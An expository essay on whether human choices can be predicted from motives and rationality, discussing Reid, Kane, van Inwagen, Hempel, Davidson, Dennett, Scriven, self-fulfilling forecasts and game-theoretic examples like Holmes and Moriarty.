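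Leibniz could still say that a perception too faint to notice inclined the man towards that coin. Reid replied that there was no evidence for such perceptions, and that it made no sense for an argument to convince us if it had never entered our thoughts. The second reply misses the point, since a faint perception might influence us without being an argument. The first was fair in 1788, but psychologists have since found some evidence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and when the researchers asked whether its position had affected them, virtually all denied it.

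This result only partly supports Leibniz. An influence people do not notice can make them more likely to choose one of several equal options, but the result does not show that such influences determine each choice, and some shoppers did pick the pair on the left.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named choices of this kind in their paper "Picking and Choosing" (1977). In their terms, we *choose* an option when we prefer it to the others for some reason. We *pick* when we have no preference among the options but would rather have one than none, as when we take one of many identical tins of soup from a supermarket shelf. People pick every day, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it. Even to toss a coin, they would first have to decide which option heads stands for, with no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

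Picking shows that a person's motives do not always settle what the person does. A determinist, who thinks that earlier causes fix everything that happens, can accept this. The position of the man's hand, the light on the coins and the state of his nerves may together fix which shilling he takes, although none of these is a motive. Reid was right to say that if anyone has ever acted without a motive, motives are not the only causes of human actions. But he also suggested that the power to act without a motive might combine with a weaker motive to outweigh a stronger one. The example of the shillings doesn't support this, because a man who can pick between equal coins may still be unable to resist a much better offer.

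Picking does limit what a forecaster can learn from motives. Someone who knows all the man's motives can be almost certain that he will pay, but has only a 1 in 200 chance of guessing which coin he will use. This hardly matters with coins, but it would matter more if the doctor's options were exactly equal. In the earlier example, this happens when she gives pay a weight of 0.4, because the better pay and the nearness of her parent then both count for 2.4. She would still have to take one of the options, and knowing her motives would not help the forecaster predict which, even though the choice would change her life.

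### Undetermined choices that have probabilities

In most important choices, however, people usually have different reasons for each option and feel torn between them. Some recent philosophers have tried to explain how such a choice could be undetermined and still depend on the person's reasons. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), the American philosopher Robert Kane describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She feels she ought to stop and help, but she also wants to advance her career and must not be late. Kane suggests that this conflict unsettles her brain activity and makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons. Nothing then fixes in advance whether she will stop, but she has her own reasons for either choice.

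Kane thinks some free actions are determined. In his view, a person who has often made difficult choices of this sort develops a character, and later actions may follow from that character with certainty. If he is right, forecasts should be very good for most of what people do and fall short mainly when someone is seriously torn. His account requires undetermined events in the brain to be large enough, or to have large enough effects, to change a decision. This is speculation, and nobody has shown that it is true.

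Timothy O'Connor, another American philosopher, has developed a view closer to Reid's. He argues in *Persons and Causes* (2000) that when people act freely, they themselves cause their decisions, and that this is not just one event in the brain causing another. In later papers he adds that a person's reasons give each option a certain probability. A strong reason for an option makes the person more likely to choose it but does not guarantee that they will.

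Suppose the doctor's reasons give her a 70% chance of moving in this sense. This chance is objective, so even a forecaster who knew everything about her could do no better than say "70%". If many doctors were in exactly her position, a forecaster who always predicted a move would be wrong about roughly three in ten of them.

### The replay argument and the luck objection

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher who believes in free will, thinks such probabilities create a serious problem. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), he imagines a woman called Alice deciding whether to lie or tell the truth. She tells the truth, though nothing before her decision determined that she would. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, repeating this a thousand times. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. As the replays continue,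 the proportion in which she tells the truth will almost certainly settle at some fixed value.

Suppose we replay the doctor's decision a thousand times and she moves in about 700 replays. Nothing in the earlier history can explain why she moves in one replay and stays in the next, because her character, her reasons and all her thoughts up to the moment of decision were the same in both. Van Inwagen argues that after watching several hundred replays, we would conclude that the result of the next one is a matter of chance. But if she moves by chance, her moving seems to be luck, and she hardly seems to have control over it. Philosophers call this the luck objection.

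Kane replies that people can be responsible for doing something even if there was a chance they would fail. Suppose a man loses his temper in an argument with his wife and swings his arm down on her glass table. Undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether he will hit it hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, it would be absurd for him to say that chance broke it, because he was trying to break it. Kane holds that the businesswoman is simultaneously trying to help the victim and to get to her meeting, so whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do for her own reasons.

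The comparison is imperfect. The man with the table was trying to do only one thing, so his effort explains the result. The businesswoman makes both efforts in every replay, so they cannot explain why one succeeds this time and the other next time. Kane can say that her conscience explains why she stopped, since she did stop because of it. But he cannot give a reason why she stopped rather than walked on. Leibniz would have insisted on one, because his principle requires a reason why each thing is so *rather than otherwise*. Someone who does not accept that principle may be satisfied with Kane's explanation.

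O'Connor answers that the doctor's decision is not a matter of chance, because she causes it. In each replay, she exercises either her power to move or her power to stay. Clarke and Reid would have agreed. Van Inwagen does not think this answer helps. If we watched the same thousand replays, with the same 700 moves, and were told that the doctor caused each decision, it would still look like chance whether she was going to cause a move or a stay. He thinks that free will exists and that determinism would rule it out, but he admits that he does not understand how an undetermined choice can be free.

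In "Free Acts and Chance" (2013), Lara Buchak questions an earlier step, van Inwagen's assumption that the proportion would settle down. She points out that nobody had given a good reason to accept it. Proportions settle down when each trial has a fixed probability, as with a fair coin. A free choice might be undetermined without having a fixed probability, so the share of replays in which the doctor moves could keep drifting without approaching 70% or any other figure. This would weaken the comparison with chance, but it would make forecasting harder, because forecasters could not be certain what the doctor would do and would also have no correct probability to find.

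The luck objection is about freedom and responsibility. Someone who accepts it could conclude that undetermined choices are not free and still believe that people sometimes make them. If a doctor's choice to move were a matter of luck, it would be no easier to predict than if it were free.

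## The view that forecasts rest on an assumption of rationality

The doctor's desire for higher pay does not by itself imply that she will do anything about it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1984) observed in *Of Human Freedom* that we seldom explain an action by saying that someone wanted to do just that. More often we say that they wanted something else and thought the action would help them get it. To predict from the doctor's desire that she will move, a forecaster must therefore also assume that she will do what seems best to her and that moving is what will seem best.

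These premises can fail separately. Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that moving will seem best to the doctor, and that she does what seems best 95% of the time. The chance that she moves is then 0.86, the sum of 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95) for the case in which moving seems best and she moves, and 0.005 (0.1 × 0.05) for the case in which staying seems best and she moves anyway. Even a forecaster who saw the options exactly as she does would be only 95% sure of her choice.

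### Edwards on the greatest apparent good

Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758), a theologian in colonial New England, would have put the second figure at 100%. He argued in *On the Freedom of the Will* (1754) that the strongest motive determines every choice. By "motive" he meant everything that, taken together, draws the mind towards an option, and the strongest motive is the one that looks most inviting beforehand. Since nothing looks inviting unless it seems good in some way, he concluded that the will always follows the greatest apparent good.

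"Good" here means only "agreeable". Edwards describes a drunkard with liquor in front of him who judges that the later misery from drinking will be worse than going without a drink now. If he drinks anyway, Edwards says, drinking must seem more agreeable to him at that moment than not drinking. So he follows the apparent good even though he expects to regret it.

If Edwards is right, forecasters can be sure that people will do what seems best to them, and are uncertain only about what will seem best. In his account, how agreeable an option looks depends on how much pleasure or trouble the person expects from it, how soon, and with what probability. It also depends on how vivid the idea is, and on the person's temper, upbringing and mood. Edwards thought the result is "some way compounded" of these, but he gave no rule for combining them and admitted that listing them all might take another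 book.

Vividness alone can reverse a forecast. Suppose the doctor gives pay and nearness equal weight, so that pay counts for 3 and nearness for 2. The evening before she has to reply, she visits her parent and finds the house cold and the fridge nearly empty. If living nearby is now twice as vivid to her, and vividness multiplies an option's value, nearness counts for 4 and she stays. Her motives haven't changed, and on an ordinary day she might say that both matter to her equally.

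Edwards's thesis may be true by definition. He conceded that an option's seeming most agreeable and the mind's preferring it are "scarcely distinct". If they are the same, whatever the drunkard does will count as what seemed most agreeable to him, and nobody can use the thesis to predict what he will do. Edwards tried to avoid this problem by defining a motive's strength as a tendency it has before the choice, and he traced that tendency to facts a forecaster might know in advance. For example, people who expect two equal pleasures will prefer the one that comes sooner, other things being equal. Such facts help with prediction, but they rarely settle it, because options usually differ in several ways at once.

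Edwards also argued that nobody could foresee a choice that had no connection with anything before it. He directs this argument at Clarke, among others, in a later section of the book, *God's certain foreknowledge of the future volitions of moral agents*. Knowing that an event will happen requires evidence, and since the event doesn't exist yet, the evidence must come from something connected with it. For an unconnected choice there is no such evidence, so even an infinite mind could not foresee it. This is a strong argument against certainty, but a choice can be loosely connected with what came before it. On O'Connor's view, for example, the doctor's reasons are evidence that she will move, though never enough to make anyone sure.

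### Hempel's schema

Most of us would not call Edwards's drunkard rational. When we predict what people will do, we usually assume something stronger than he did, namely that they will take reasonable means to their ends, given what they believe. This is the rationality assumption. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), set out exactly where it enters. He had already discussed the subject in "Rational Action", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* dates to 1961. He was writing about explanations of past actions, but his schema works equally well for forecasts:

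1. The agent is in a situation of type *C*.
2. The agent is rational.
3. Any rational agent in a situation of type *C* does *x*.
4. Therefore, the agent does *x*.

The "situation" includes the agent's aims, her beliefs about what she can do and what would result, and any moral or other rules she accepts.

Hempel was arguing against William Dray, a philosopher of history who thought that we explain an action by showing that it was appropriate given the agent's reasons. Hempel objected that this gives us grounds for believing that it would have been rational for the agent to do *x*, but not that the agent did it. Forecasters often make the same mistake. Proving that the doctor would be sensible to move does not by itself give any reason to expect that she will, because she may not be sensible.

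Hempel counted all three premises as empirical, so a forecaster could be wrong about any of them.

| Premise | What the forecaster has to find out | How it could be false of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| She is in situation *C* | Her aims, beliefs, options and principles | She believes her parent would come with her, and the forecaster doesn't know this |
| She is rational | Whether she is disposed to act rationally at the time | She is exhausted and forgets about the cost of housing |
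| Any rational agent in *C* does *x* | How people who pass the tests for rationality act in *C* | Rational people in her position do not all choose the same job |

The third premise may look more like a definition of "rational" than a fact about people. Hempel answered that psychologists need objective tests for rationality, as they do for intelligence, and that once they have such tests, they can find out by observation how rational people behave.

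It is also doubtful that a rational person always has only one rational choice. In an example of Hempel's, someone may draw one ball from either of two urns and keep it. The first urn contains platinum and lead balls, and the second contains gold and silver balls, in unknown proportions. Platinum is worth 1,000 to the person drawing, gold 100, silver 10 and lead 1. A cautious person compares the worst results and draws from the second urn, since silver is better than lead. An optimist compares the best results and draws from the first, since platinum is better than gold. Decision theorists have proposed both rules, and several others. Hempel reports that they have also listed conditions that any such rule should satisfy, each of which looks reasonable, and proved that no rule satisfies them all. So a forecaster might know that someone is rational, everything she believes and how much she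 values each ball, and still not know which urn she will choose.

Hempel sometimes weakened the third premise. In a 1963 version, which *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) reproduces, a rational agent in the situation "will probably do *x*". This is more realistic, but the premises now only make the conclusion likely.

A forecaster must also know which options will occur to the agent. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck, who led the Prussian government, shortened a telegram from his king so that the French would take it as an insult and go to war. In his memoirs he explained why he wanted a war and why he expected the edited text to start one. Hempel thought the decision was close to fully rational, but he noted that Bismarck's reasons do not explain why he thought of editing the telegram. To predict the edit, a diplomat in Paris who knew that Bismarck was clever and wanted war would still have had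 to think of it too.

By contrast, an engineer with a fully specified design problem is very predictable. If she knows the permitted solutions, the probabilities, the value of each result and the rule for choosing the best, anyone else who can solve the problem can predict her answer.

People can change their aims too. *Explaining the Explainers* cites Thomas Becket, who gave up his old way of life when he became Archbishop of Canterbury. It argues that Hempel's schema could hardly explain this, because people can revise or reject the rules they try to live by. Hempel could reply that Becket's new aims were part of his new situation, and that he acted rationally given those aims. This may be true, but it would not have helped Henry II predict Becket's choices. Henry had appointed him in the hope of controlling the Church, and had to judge him by the aims he had shown as chancellor.

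### One reason among many

Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) contains two separate arguments that motives cannot yield exact predictions. The first is in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which defends the view that reasons cause actions. If a man exercises because he wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will work, Davidson holds that this want and this belief cause him to exercise. But it isn't a law that everyone with the same want and belief will exercise, since some people who have both don't.

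After a man has exercised, we call his wish to lose weight *the* reason. Beforehand, it was only one consideration, and he may also have been tired, short of time and worried about his knee. Davidson concludes that predicting actions from reasons requires a way to weigh all the agent's desires and beliefs against each other, which an explanation that names one reason does not provide.

People therefore easily overestimate how well motives predict choices. The doctor's friends will say she did it for the money if she moves, and just as confidently that she did it for her parent if she stays. They may be right in either case, but none of them could have said in advance which she would choose. Davidson compares this to seeing a rock break a window. The observer is certain that the rock broke it, but doesn't know any law that would let him predict which blows will break which windows.

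A forecaster also cannot always learn the relative strength of people's reasons by asking them. Davidson imagines a person who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner would rather believe he acted from the kinder motive, and he may be mistaken about which one made him do it.

This argument identifies what a forecaster needs but leaves open whether anyone could get it. Davidson had tried to get it himself in an experiment with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, published in 1957. They asked people to choose between pairs of small bets, for example on the roll of a die with unusual markings. According to Hempel, the choices agreed quite well with the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. But the values and probabilities had to be each person's own,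 and people are normally unaware of them. Whether one can measure the strength of motives this way before a choice is a separate problem. Davidson's second argument implies that even very good measurements would not give us laws like those of physics.

### Why there are no strict laws about motives

Davidson gave this argument in "Mental Events" (1970). He held that no strict laws connect mental descriptions, such as "believes it is raining", with physical ones, and that none let us predict mental events or actions from motives. A strict law holds without exception, not only "other things being equal".

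His reason concerns how we find out what people believe and want. Hempel had pointed out that we can test claims about beliefs and claims about aims only together. If Henry believes that the streets are slushy and wants to keep his feet dry, he will put on galoshes. If he goes out in slippers, we may decide that he hasn't heard about the slush, or that he doesn't mind wet feet. We will be very reluctant to say that he knows about the slush, hates wet feet, has galoshes by the door and plenty of time, and wears slippers for no reason.

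Davidson thought that we have to find people largely rational in order to attribute beliefs and desires to them. If a man's supposed beliefs and desires made no sense together and had nothing to do with his behaviour, we would have no grounds for saying that he had them.

Physicists and physiologists are not bound by any such rule, so they can identify a brain state without asking whether it makes sense alongside the person's other brain states. Suppose researchers find that everyone they have scanned in a certain brain state believes it is raining. They then scan a woman in the same state who has left her umbrella at home, hung out the washing and told her neighbours how dry it is. They would naturally say that she does not believe it is raining, and that their generalisation has an exception. If it is always possible for considerations of this kind to outweigh the scan, the generalisation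 can never be a strict law.

Davidson accepted that choices have causes. He thought that every mental event is also a physical event, and that strict laws apply to it when we describe it physically. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13, and Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes. The laws that would predict the damage precisely use other concepts. Similarly, Laplace's intelligence might calculate exactly how the doctor's hand will move across the contract, but nobody could be certain from her beliefs and desires alone that she will sign it.

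If Davidson is right, Hume was wrong to expect that we could be certain of someone's actions if we knew enough about their character and motives. Some uncertainty would remain because of the concepts we use to describe character and motives. But we cannot infer from the argument how much. Geologists and biologists also have few laws without exceptions, yet many of their predictions are extremely reliable.

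Researchers also might not always trust the assumption of rationality over the scan. If they had scanned a million people without finding an exception, they might decide that the woman with the washing did believe it was raining and was behaving oddly. Davidson would have to say that they had changed the meaning of "believe", which may be true but is difficult to prove.

### Dennett's intentional stance

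If we have to treat people as largely rational to say what they believe, we can start from the same assumption when we predict what they will do. Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a method that does this in *True Believers* and compares it with two others. From the *physical stance*, we work out what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its maker intended, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. When neither is practical, we can take the *intentional stance* and treat the object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

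The forecaster first works out what the agent *ought* to believe, given its place in the world. These beliefs are usually all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next the forecaster works out what the agent ought to want, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adding whatever it believes to be the best means to these. Finally, the forecaster predicts that the agent will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation, such as a friend's lie or a trick of the light.

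Dennett thinks we use this method constantly, and so easily that we hardly notice. He asks why Oxford should not let each of its colleges invent and award its own degrees. Most people, without knowing anyone at Oxford, can quickly imagine what the colleges would do, how students and employers would respond, and why the result would be bad.

In another of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner. She asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. A human listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew all the physics but nothing about beliefs and desires would find this prediction miraculous, because the car could take countless routes. The husband might still have an accident or forget the wine. Dennett writes that such patterns impose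 themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor" (reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*).

Reasoning from an agent's beliefs and desires is good at ruling out foolish choices. A chess computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. But Dennett says only that this reasoning will give a definite answer in many cases. If 4 of the computer's 30 legal moves are about equally good, a forecaster who knows only that it wants to win can safely rule out the other 26 and has a one in four chance of naming the move.

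Dennett also mentions a diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Someone using the method could predict that a hungry man in a restaurant will order food, but nobody could attribute such a specific desire to him until he stated it.

The doctor falls within this range. She ought to want a comfortable income and her parent's safety, so the forecaster can be confident that she will not give up both. Dennett's rules do not determine how much more she ought to want one than the other, and there may be no exact answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), thought that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that we destroy them if we insist on making them precise.

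An agent is even harder to predict in unfamiliar situations. The LessWrong post *grokking the intentional stance* argues that forecasters then need further assumptions about how the agent's mind works. One of these is about its world model, its internal picture of what its actions would cause, because a forecaster who knows the agent's goal but not its world model can't be sure what it will do.

### Weakness of will and framing

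Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards as circumstances require. He leaves aside how to revise it when people are irrational, but a forecaster can't ignore that question, because people are irrational fairly often.

One kind of irrationality is weakness of will, which Davidson defines as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that, all things considered, the other would be better. Suppose the doctor thinks it over for a month, decides that moving would be better, tells her friends so, and then turns the job down on the last day. Nobody has offered her anything new, and she still thinks moving would be better.

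Edwards would say that at the moment of writing, staying seemed more agreeable to her. This saves his thesis, but then a forecaster cannot rely on her considered judgment as evidence of what she will do. Davidson would say that her causally strongest reason need not be the one she considers the best grounds for acting. On his view, her judgment was sincere and she acted against it. So the relative force of her reasons, which a forecaster needs to know, differs from the ranking she would give if asked.

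Framing effects are a different problem, because the people who show them may not know they are being inconsistent. In "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same options, reworded as letting 400 people die for certain and taking a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

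Hempel had already noticed that a person may accept one statement and refuse to accept a logically equivalent one. He concluded that the wording matters when we specify someone's beliefs. The first premise of his schema must therefore include the words in which the agent thinks of her options. His third premise is doubtful if rational agents are supposed to ignore such differences.

Forecasters who know about the bias can use it to improve their predictions. Suppose they have to predict each person's answer in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A forecaster who assumes that wording makes no difference has to make the same prediction for both groups. The best choice is to predict the gamble every time, which is right for 28% of the first group and 78% of the second, or about 53% overall. A forecaster who knows about framing predicts the certain option for the first group and the gamble for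 the second, and is right about 75% of the time.

Critics of the rationality assumption can say that the second forecaster did better by abandoning it. This forecaster relied on the regularity that people tend to avoid risk when a result is described as a gain and accept it when the same result is described as a loss. Hume would have accepted this kind of regularity, which doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is reasonable. As psychologists discover more biases, forecasters might assume rationality only as a first guess in cases that nobody has studied.

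A defender can answer that discovering the bias required assuming a great deal of rationality. Tversky and Kahneman had to suppose that people understood the question, wanted fewer deaths and chose the programme they preferred. If someone's answers had no connection with one another or with anything she seemed to want, we would wonder whether she had read the question rather than conclude that she had a bias. The critic may accept this and still point out that people can understand a question without being consistent about risk. Davidson, at least, requires only that people be *largely* rational, and a largely rational person can make the same mistake every time.

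Hempel suggested that we might treat the rational agent as physicists treat an ideal gas. No real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly, but many come close over a wide range of conditions, and more complicated laws explain most of the deviations. On this view, correcting for a known bias improves a forecast of a person's choice, just as correcting for pressure improves a forecast of a gas's behavior. But Hempel saw that physicists need only a few measurements to tell when a gas will behave almost ideally, while the conditions under which a person will act almost rationally are vague. Fatigue, pain, distraction and lack of time can all interfere, and the list has no definite end.

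A forecaster who knows about framing also has to know which frame the agent is using. The researchers chose the wording in the experiment, but the doctor will describe her options to herself. Suppose there is some risk that the new hospital will close. If she compares the new salary with her current one, taking the job is a gamble for a gain, and she will tend to refuse it. If she has spent two weeks looking at houses she could afford only on the new salary, staying may feel like a certain loss, and she will be more willing to gamble. A forecaster could know her motives and understand the bias, but still predict the wrong choice because he didn't know about the houses.

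## The view that a reasoning agent can upset forecasts of itself

Some philosophers and economists think that choices are also hard to predict because people can respond to forecasts of what they will do, and that this would remain true even if earlier causes fixed every choice. A tide table has no effect on the tide, but telling the doctor what she is going to do might affect what she does. If her brother tells her she is bound to take the job, she may feel relieved and take it, or she may decide that he has never understood her and stay. Even if he says nothing, she can probably guess what he expects.

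### A forecast that changes the person who accepts it

In *Man as a Mechanism*, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay (1960) imagined a super-scientist who could see everything going on in a man's brain and calculate what the man was about to decide. MacKay then asked what would happen if the man read the calculation and believed it.

Some forecasts would still be correct after the man read them. Reading a forecast of his breathing rate may excite him and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this. If the man takes 14 breaths a minute and reading any forecast adds two, a forecast of 16 will be correct.

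MacKay thought that a man would be wrong to believe any description a scientist gave him of the part of his brain that takes in the description, because believing it would change that part. The scientist's forecast could still be right as long as he kept it to himself.

The scientist might instead describe the brain as it will be once the man has accepted the description. MacKay later replied that such a description would be correct only if the man accepted it, so the man would not be mistaken if he rejected it.

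MacKay also claimed that the scientist's forecast is not "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth. This goes too far, because "It is raining and Tom doesn't realise it" can be true even though Tom would make it false by believing it.

The argument is also limited to complete descriptions of a person's brain, and a forecast that the doctor will move is far less detailed. If she would move whether or not she heard the forecast, she can accept it and be right. She would be wrong to accept it only if accepting it would change her mind.

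### Scriven's contrarian

Some people would always change their minds to prove a forecaster wrong. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes an agent who cares more about doing this than about any difference between the options. In the earlier example, a doctor who gives pay and nearness equal weight values moving at 3 and staying at 2. She would be such a contrarian if surprising the forecaster were worth more than 1 to her. Scriven thought such motives are common in cards, business, love and war.

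If the forecaster tells the doctor whether she will move or stay, she does the opposite. Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret may not prevent this. Suppose the doctor knows all the information that the forecaster has about her, and can calculate everything that follows from it before she has to choose. If the information implied that she would move, she would work this out and stay. If it implied that she would stay, she would move. True information therefore cannot imply either choice, so the forecaster has no forecast to keep secret.

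This challenges Hume and Mill because, on Scriven's account, learning more about the doctor does not help to predict her choice if she learns it too.

Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply predictability, not that her choice has no cause. He thought that we could explain the choice exactly afterwards, and that a programmer could easily make a computer, which obeys the laws of physics, behave in the same contrary way.

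A critic could say that Scriven assumes what he needs to prove, because someone about whom we knew everything might have to do what we predicted. Scriven replied with an experiment. A forecaster guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment is good evidence that Scriven can defy any forecast announced to him, but he still has to show that he could work out a forecast that nobody had announced.

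### Whether both sides can finish calculating

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument requires both the forecaster and the doctor to have enough time. If the forecaster runs out of time, his failure shows only that he was too slow. If the doctor runs out of time, she cannot work out the forecast, and so cannot be sure of defying it. But the forecaster has to predict the result of the doctor's calculations, which include her attempt to reproduce his. The time each needs therefore depends on how much calculating the other does.

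Suppose, for simplicity, that each can finish only with at least an hour more computing time than the other. If the doctor has 10 hours, the forecaster needs 11, but then the doctor needs 12. Either could beat any particular opponent if given enough time, but they can never both finish. Lewis and Richardson compared this to an arms race in which there may be no pair of armament levels that satisfies both countries.

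This is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. It may mean that each could do enough if the other's time were fixed, which is plausible. Scriven needs it to mean that both could do enough against each other. He wanted to show that one agent would beat every possible forecaster, but without this premise he can show only that each forecaster would lose to some possible agent.

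He might ask us to imagine a doctor who can put off her choice until she has finished, however long it takes. Lewis and Richardson replied that if she can be unlimited, so can the forecaster, and then neither would ever stop. They did not accept that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle. (Real doctors also have to answer job offers by a certain date.)

They said they could find no reason to believe that the two sides can both finish, and that a convincing reason to reject this premise was that it led to Scriven's conclusion. They did not prove the premise false, and their second point would not persuade someone who already finds his conclusion plausible. But Scriven claimed to have a proof, so it was up to him to defend the premise.

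Working out what the doctor will do and then predicting the reverse doesn't help the forecaster either. However many times he reverses his forecast, he must eventually settle on one, and a doctor with enough time will work it out and do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson's objection helps him only if he keeps his forecast secret, because if he tells her, she needs no computing time to defy it.

### Public forecasts that come true

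Most people who hear a forecast don't want to defeat it, but it may still affect what they do. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can often allow for this effect. Simon considered elections, where news that a candidate is ahead may win or lose them votes. Grunberg and Modigliani discussed prices. If farmers hear that wheat will be expensive, they may plant more and bring the price down.

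Suppose an official wants to announce what share of a town's residents will drive to the coast on a public holiday. Some residents dislike crowds, so if the official announces a share *p*, the share who actually go is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If the official announces 80%, only 40% will go. If the official announces 40%, then 60% will go. The forecast comes true only if the announced share equals the actual share:

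*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, which gives 1.5*p* = 0.8, or *p* ≈ 0.533.

If the official announces 53.3%, then 53.3% of the residents will go.

There is always a forecast that stays correct after it is announced, provided that a small change in the announced share causes only a small change in the actual share. On a square graph with the announced share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, the forecast is correct wherever the two are equal, which is along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. People's responses form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so the line must meet the diagonal somewhere.

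The official still has to know how people will respond, which might be as hard to discover as their motives. There may also be more than one correct forecast. Depositors may leave their money in a bank if they hear that nobody is worried about it, but rush to withdraw it if they hear that everyone else is about to. A forecaster who could make either forecast come true by announcing it would be deciding what happens as well as predicting it.

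Scriven objected that people do not always respond smoothly to forecasts. Some voters may switch sides as soon as a forecast puts a candidate above 50%, because he is then predicted to win. Suppose a candidate has 54% support, but voters making up 8% of the electorate will desert him if they hear he is going to win. He will get 46% if the pollster announces anything above 50% and 54% otherwise, so no announcement is correct. If the deserters made up only 3% of the electorate, the pollster could correctly announce 51%.

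The doctor who wants to prove her brother wrong is an extreme case of an agent upsetting forecasts of itself. If he can say only "you will move" or "you will stay", she will do the opposite of whichever he says, and he has no forecast in between to try.

The forecaster might announce a probability instead. Scriven thought that a contrarian could defeat this too, by choosing an option (100 − *r*)% of the time when told he will choose it *r*% of the time. But if the forecaster says 50%, the contrarian will choose the option 50% of the time, and the forecast will be right. Scriven's rule is continuous, so one announcement has to come true. The contrarian needs a rule with a jump in it, such as never choosing the option after hearing 50% or more, and always choosing it after hearing less.

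### Holmes and Moriarty

Two people may also try to forecast each other. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, on his way to the Continent. As it leaves, he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a special train to catch him. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty has the same choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

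If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too. Holmes foresees this and decides on Canterbury. Moriarty foresees that and also decides on Canterbury, so Holmes should go to Dover after all. Morgenstern thought that more knowledge would never end this chain of reasoning, and that someone would have to make an arbitrary decision.

Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann gave a different answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave each outcome a number for its value to Moriarty and assumed that Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains.

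| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Catching Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes, which is worth minus 50 to Moriarty. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, and this counts as a draw.

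Let *m* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100*m* − 50(1 − *m*), or 150*m* − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 100(1 − *m*). The two expected payoffs are equal when *m* = 0.6, and Moriarty can then expect 40 whatever Holmes does. With any other value of *m*, Holmes could keep Moriarty's expected payoff below 40 by choosing the right station.

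Now let *h* be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty's expected payoff is 100*h* if he goes to Dover and −50*h* + 100(1 − *h*) if he goes to Canterbury. The two payoffs are equal when *h* = 0.4. So Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. The chance that they meet is (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6), or 48%. In Conan Doyle's story, each makes his more likely choice, and Holmes watches from Canterbury as Moriarty's train goes past.

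Even if Moriarty knows exactly what Holmes wants and knows he is following this solution, he can be only 60% sure of finding him at Canterbury. A newspaper could print both men's probabilities, and neither man would have any reason to change his plans. In this respect the probabilities are like the official's forecast of 53.3%. But if the newspaper printed "Holmes will get off at Canterbury" and both men believed that Moriarty would act on it, Holmes would go to Dover.

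The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one solution in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Games with infinitely many options may have none. Kuniavsky (2012), in *Mechanisms and Behavior Prediction*, uses a game with no such solution to argue that no finite procedure known to the players could predict how people behave in every game. In his example, two shops must each charge more than a certain limit, so there is no lowest permitted price and either shop can always charge a little less. But real prices come in whole pennies, so we can't learn much about real shops from this example.

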